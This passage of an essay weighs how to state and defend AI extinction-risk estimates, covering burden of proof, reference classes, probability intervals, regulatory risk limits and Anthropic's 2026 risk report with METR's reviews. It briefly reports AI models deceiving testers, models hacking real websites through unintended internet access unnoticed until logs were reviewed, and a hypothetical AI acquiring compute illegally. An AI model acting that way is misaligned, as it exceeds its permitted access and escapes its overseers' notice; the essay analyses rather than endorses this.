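| Evidence needed to reach 0.1 percent | about 2,000 to 1 | about 25 to 1 |

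Even the person who strongly favours the safe framework would need evidence of about 25 to 1 to say "below 0.1 percent", and the writer doubts that ordinary observations will provide it. New evidence may even make the two people disagree more. If an AI system finds many unknown security flaws, one person may see a dangerous ability and the other a chance to fix them.

A commenter objected with a story about another planet. Its inhabitants have never seen a meteor hit, but their telescopes show one the size of a moon heading straight for them. They can work out what will happen from physics and geology, so it would be absurd to call their risk of extinction unknowable. The commenter thought that we, too, already know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics, and that a perfectly patient reasoner could use that knowledge to settle the argument about AI.

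The writer agreed about the meteor, since the inhabitants understand how it moves, but answered that a large amount of data doesn't help in choosing between the two frameworks if both predict it equally well.

That answer is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the frameworks predict the same things. The commenter's best point is that each framework is built from smaller claims, many of which people can check, such as how often AI systems deceive their testers. So far, though, the evidence favours the writer, because neither the existential risk tournament's resolved questions nor the Forecasting Research Institute's later search for revealing questions did much to settle the disagreement about extinction.

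The writer proposes that rivals agree in advance on an early sign of danger, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. One example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of computing power illegally and without human help. The sceptics in the institute's study did something similar when they named a finding that would raise their estimate tenfold.

The writer also argues that nobody could ever confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because a recovery might still come later, however long people wait. This is a good reason to avoid that phrase in a forecast, but it doesn't affect a claim about whether everyone will be dead by the end of 2100.

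### One percent by default

The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell have argued about the burden of proof in debates over longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Many longtermists believe the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low, a claim they call the time of perils hypothesis. If they are right, surviving the next few centuries could secure an enormous future.

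Thorstad found the arguments for this hypothesis inconclusive. Chappell replied that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable, because even a 1 percent chance of an astronomically valuable future makes the expected stakes very high. A critic would therefore have to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely.

Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone answers a criticism by giving the disputed claim a modest-looking probability without offering new evidence. He points out that anyone can do this for any claim. As an example, he invents a "time of carols" hypothesis, on which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would give it a probability below 10^−100. The time of perils hypothesis is less silly, but the versions behind the largest estimates combine several strong claims. They require the risk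 to be roughly 10 to 20 percent this century, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then to stay low for perhaps a million years or longer. Thorstad thinks the default probability for such a combination is tiny, and that anyone who gives it 1 percent owes an argument for doing so.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him, and that his numbers only illustrated a point about how to calculate. Showing that a hypothesis is probably false, he argued, does not show that it contributes little to the expected value. He also rejected Thorstad's view of the burden of proof. He thought that anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer that person a reason. Since reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, he called it "just stacking the deck" to treat one's own starting point as correct until the other side produces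 extensive argument.

A critic can easily challenge an estimate of "below 0.1 percent" by saying that the author must surely allow a 1 percent chance that the technology has a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. If the author agrees, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 percentage points, so the total can't be below 0.1 percent.

Thorstad is right that the author doesn't have to agree. Rival views exclude each other, so at most 100 can have a probability of 1 percent each, and an imaginative person can name far more than that. But Chappell's reply helps the critic too. All the probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so an author who gives almost no probability to the dangerous views gives nearly all of it to the safe ones. She needs reasons for that, and calling her own view the default doesn't provide them.

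It also matters how specific the claim is. One commenter noted that the risk of extinction could be high for a while and then fall in many ways, and that people have an obvious motive to bring this about, whereas the carols example requires a very particular future that nobody wants. The claim "This technology will kill everyone by 2100" is similarly broad. It covers every route to that outcome, so it is harder to dismiss than one detailed story.

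Thorstad doesn't assign a probability to the time of perils hypothesis in his academic papers. He explained that he hadn't given adequate grounds for one, so he says only that the arguments are inconclusive. A person who doubts the case for catastrophe can do the same, and then she doesn't have to defend a figure of 0.1 percent, because she hasn't asserted it.

### Choosing the comparison to shift the burden

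People often shift the burden of giving reasons through their choice of reference class, without mentioning it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against numerical estimates of AI extinction risk, draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that every interpretation of probability faces a reference class problem. To give a one-off event a probability, a person must first decide what kind of event it is. Extinction caused by AI could be a new technology going wrong, the loss of a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different number.

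Suppose a sceptic groups the prediction of an AI catastrophe with earlier predictions of the end of the world. If she counts 998 of these, all false, Laplace's rule gives the next one a probability of 0.1 percent, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who fears AI. Her opponent groups the arrival of AI with cases where a more intelligent species appeared, so anyone offering reassurance has to explain why the less intelligent species will be fine this time.

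When someone calls a 95 percent chance of doom from AI overconfident, people who take the danger seriously tend to reply that 5 percent is just as confident in the other direction, and then propose a reference class in which 95 percent looks modest. One writer who shares their concern compared this to a game of tennis and asked them to stop. People who have mostly heard about the end of the world from cranks and swindlers reasonably demand a lot of evidence, and a new reference class looks to them like another trick. The writer recommended giving them the evidence directly.

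A critic who also worries about AI accepted this as advice on persuasion but not as a general rule of reasoning, because suspicion of cranks is a good guide for some listeners and a bad one for others.

The record of failed prophecies is about people who make predictions, not about technologies. It is a useful starting point for someone who knows only that a stranger made a prediction. Once she has looked at the stranger's reasons, they may put the prediction in a very different class from those based on dreams or numerology. If she chooses not to look, she can reasonably decline to believe the stranger, but she can't use the 998 failures to claim that the probability is "below 0.1 percent" when the prediction rests on other grounds.

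### Giving an interval

A person who can't choose between frameworks can state a lower and an upper probability instead of one number. One way to define them uses bets. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 million if the event happens. Her lower probability corresponds to the most she would pay for the ticket, and her upper probability to the least she would accept for selling one. At a price in between, she would neither buy nor sell. (For extinction the bet is imaginary, since nobody would collect.)

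Suppose her interval runs from 0.0001 to 5 percent. She would pay at most $1 for the ticket and sell it for no less than $50,000. She has asserted that the risk is at most 5 percent, but she has neither asserted nor denied that it is below 0.1 percent, because her interval includes figures on both sides of 0.1. If she tells a newspaper that the risk "could be as low as one in a million", her statement is true but omits the upper end of the interval, which matters most.

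New evidence changes both ends of the interval. To bring the whole interval below 0.1 percent, she needs evidence of about 53 to 1 for safety, enough to move the upper end from odds of 19 to 1 against catastrophe to 999 to 1. But if the rival frameworks disagree about what the evidence means, the interval can grow. Suppose one framework treats a discovery as 4 to 1 evidence for danger, the other treats it as 4 to 1 evidence for safety, and she can't say which is right. The upper end then rises to about 17 percent and the lower end falls to 0.000025 percent.

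If she gives an interval, she still needs reasons for its limits, such as why it stops at 5 percent and not at 20. If she includes every expert estimate, it will run from 0 to nearly 100 percent and exclude almost nothing. An interval is also appropriate only if she has no view about which figures inside it are more likely. If she gives 99 percent weight to 0.0001 percent and 1 percent weight to 5 percent, she can average them to get a probability of about 0.05 percent.

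Cosmos Institute would go further and give no number. Its essay relies on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. The institute also asks what outcome could show that a 30 percent estimate of doom was wrong. That question is just as hard to answer for an estimate of "below 0.1 percent".

### Does the decision need the bound?

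Many arguments about the number are unnecessary, because the same decision would be right across most of the disputed range. Even at 0.1 percent the expected toll is 8 million deaths, so proving that the risk is no higher than that doesn't show that precautions are a waste of money. It is more useful to ask how high the risk would have to be for a particular precaution to be worth its cost.

Suppose a government will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death, roughly as American agencies do. A programme of inspections costs $5 billion, the equivalent of 500 lives, and removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk is *p*, the inspections save *p* × 800 million expected lives, so they are worth paying for if *p* is above about 0.00006 percent. The table shows the same calculation for two more expensive measures, also with invented figures.

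| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth the cost if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | $5 billion | a tenth | 0.00006% |
| A long delay | $10 trillion | half | 0.025% |
| A permanent ban | $100 trillion | half | 0.25% |

Someone whose interval runs from 0.0001 to 5 percent can support the inspections at once, because they are worth the cost at every figure in that interval. A proof that the risk is below 0.1 percent wouldn't change that. It also wouldn't settle the argument about the delay, which depends on whether the risk is above or below 0.025 percent. It would settle only the argument about the ban. People who oppose a ban by claiming that the risk is below 0.1 percent may therefore have a good argument, but they can't reuse it against inspections.

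This calculation counts only people alive today. Longtermists would count future generations too, which lowers all three thresholds and brings back the dispute between Thorstad and Chappell. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this method because multiplying a made-up probability by billions of lives can justify almost anything. They prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways thought such policies should also help if the risk is high. The inspections could meet both conditions if they also caught ordinary faults.

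Governments already act on dangers whose probability nobody knows. Cosmos Institute observes that they prepare for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is. Governments can fund several approaches at once, begin with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and require a developer to reach visible milestones before it expands. These methods help less when the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself.

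### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and AI

In some industries, regulators have decided in advance what level of risk to tolerate and who has to show that the risk is within it. Aircraft makers must show that any single failure that would destroy an airliner has a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It also wants a reactor to add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, or about 1 in 2 million a year. For AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting extinction risk to around one in 100 million a year.

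| Limit | Chance in a year | Chance in a century | Who would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of fatal failure, in an airliner that never landed | 1 in 114,000 | 0.09% | everyone on board |
| Serious core damage in one reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | possibly nobody |
| Death of one person living near a reactor | 1 in 2 million | 0.005% | that person |
| Human extinction, "0.1 percent this century" | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | everyone |
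| Human extinction, Russell's suggestion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | everyone |

A risk of 0.1 percent a century is almost the same per hour as the limit for one type of failure in an airliner, which carries a few hundred people. Even if we consider only one person's chance of dying, 0.1 percent a century is 20 times the maximum the nuclear regulator aims for when someone lives near a reactor. So an author who calls a risk acceptable because it is below 0.1 percent a century applies a much looser standard than these industries do.

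Aircraft makers can show that they meet their limit because they have test results and long records for most parts. No AI developer has comparable evidence for a risk of one in 100 million, or even one in 1,000, so the outcome effectively depends on who bears the burden of proof. Developers can't build the technology if they have to prove that they are under the limit, but they can if a regulator has to prove that they are over it. A government that sets such a limit should admit that it is choosing who bears that burden, rather than present the result as a finding about the risk.

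### How one developer words its claims

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has to give the public some account of these risks, and it does so mostly in words. In August 2026 it published a report on the models it had by 15 July. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the report's four risk ratings rose, but neither went above "low". One covered chemical and biological weapons of known types. Anthropic had discovered a gap in its safeguards that lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The other covered misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and rose from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

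Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on a chain of likelihoods stated in words. It rates severe misalignment that widely affects a model's behaviour and has gone unnoticed as "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments, rating such misalignment "unlikely" on the basis of two and "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of the other two. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent catastrophic harm.

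A reader can't tell from the words alone whether this amounts to more or less than 0.1 percent. In Kucharski's quiz, the median reader took "highly unlikely" to mean 5 percent. If "very unlikely" also means 5 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance that the misalignment exists and the company fails to contain it is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 percent. The total is then below 0.1 percent only if fewer than one in 20 of those failures lead to catastrophe. Anthropic may have much smaller numbers in mind, but a reader would have to guess them.

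In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's conclusion that its arguments would support calling the risk "very low", but that it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Mowshowitz agreed with this choice, which allows for an error in the argument without putting a number on it. He was less convinced by the claim that the models probably can't do harm without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz pointed to a set of tests in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records.

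METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined the company's claims about a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research enough to lead to catastrophe. Its staff saw a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

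METR's agreement is useful evidence because its staff saw material that outsiders can't. But the public can't check most of their reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less evidence for METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it removed nothing from it.

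The threshold dispute also shows how a bound can be accurate and still uninformative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared Anthropic's public and private statements about the speed of its research. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An author whose best estimate of a risk is 0.098 percent can likewise say "below 0.1 percent" truthfully, but readers will probably imagine a much wider margin unless she also gives the estimate.
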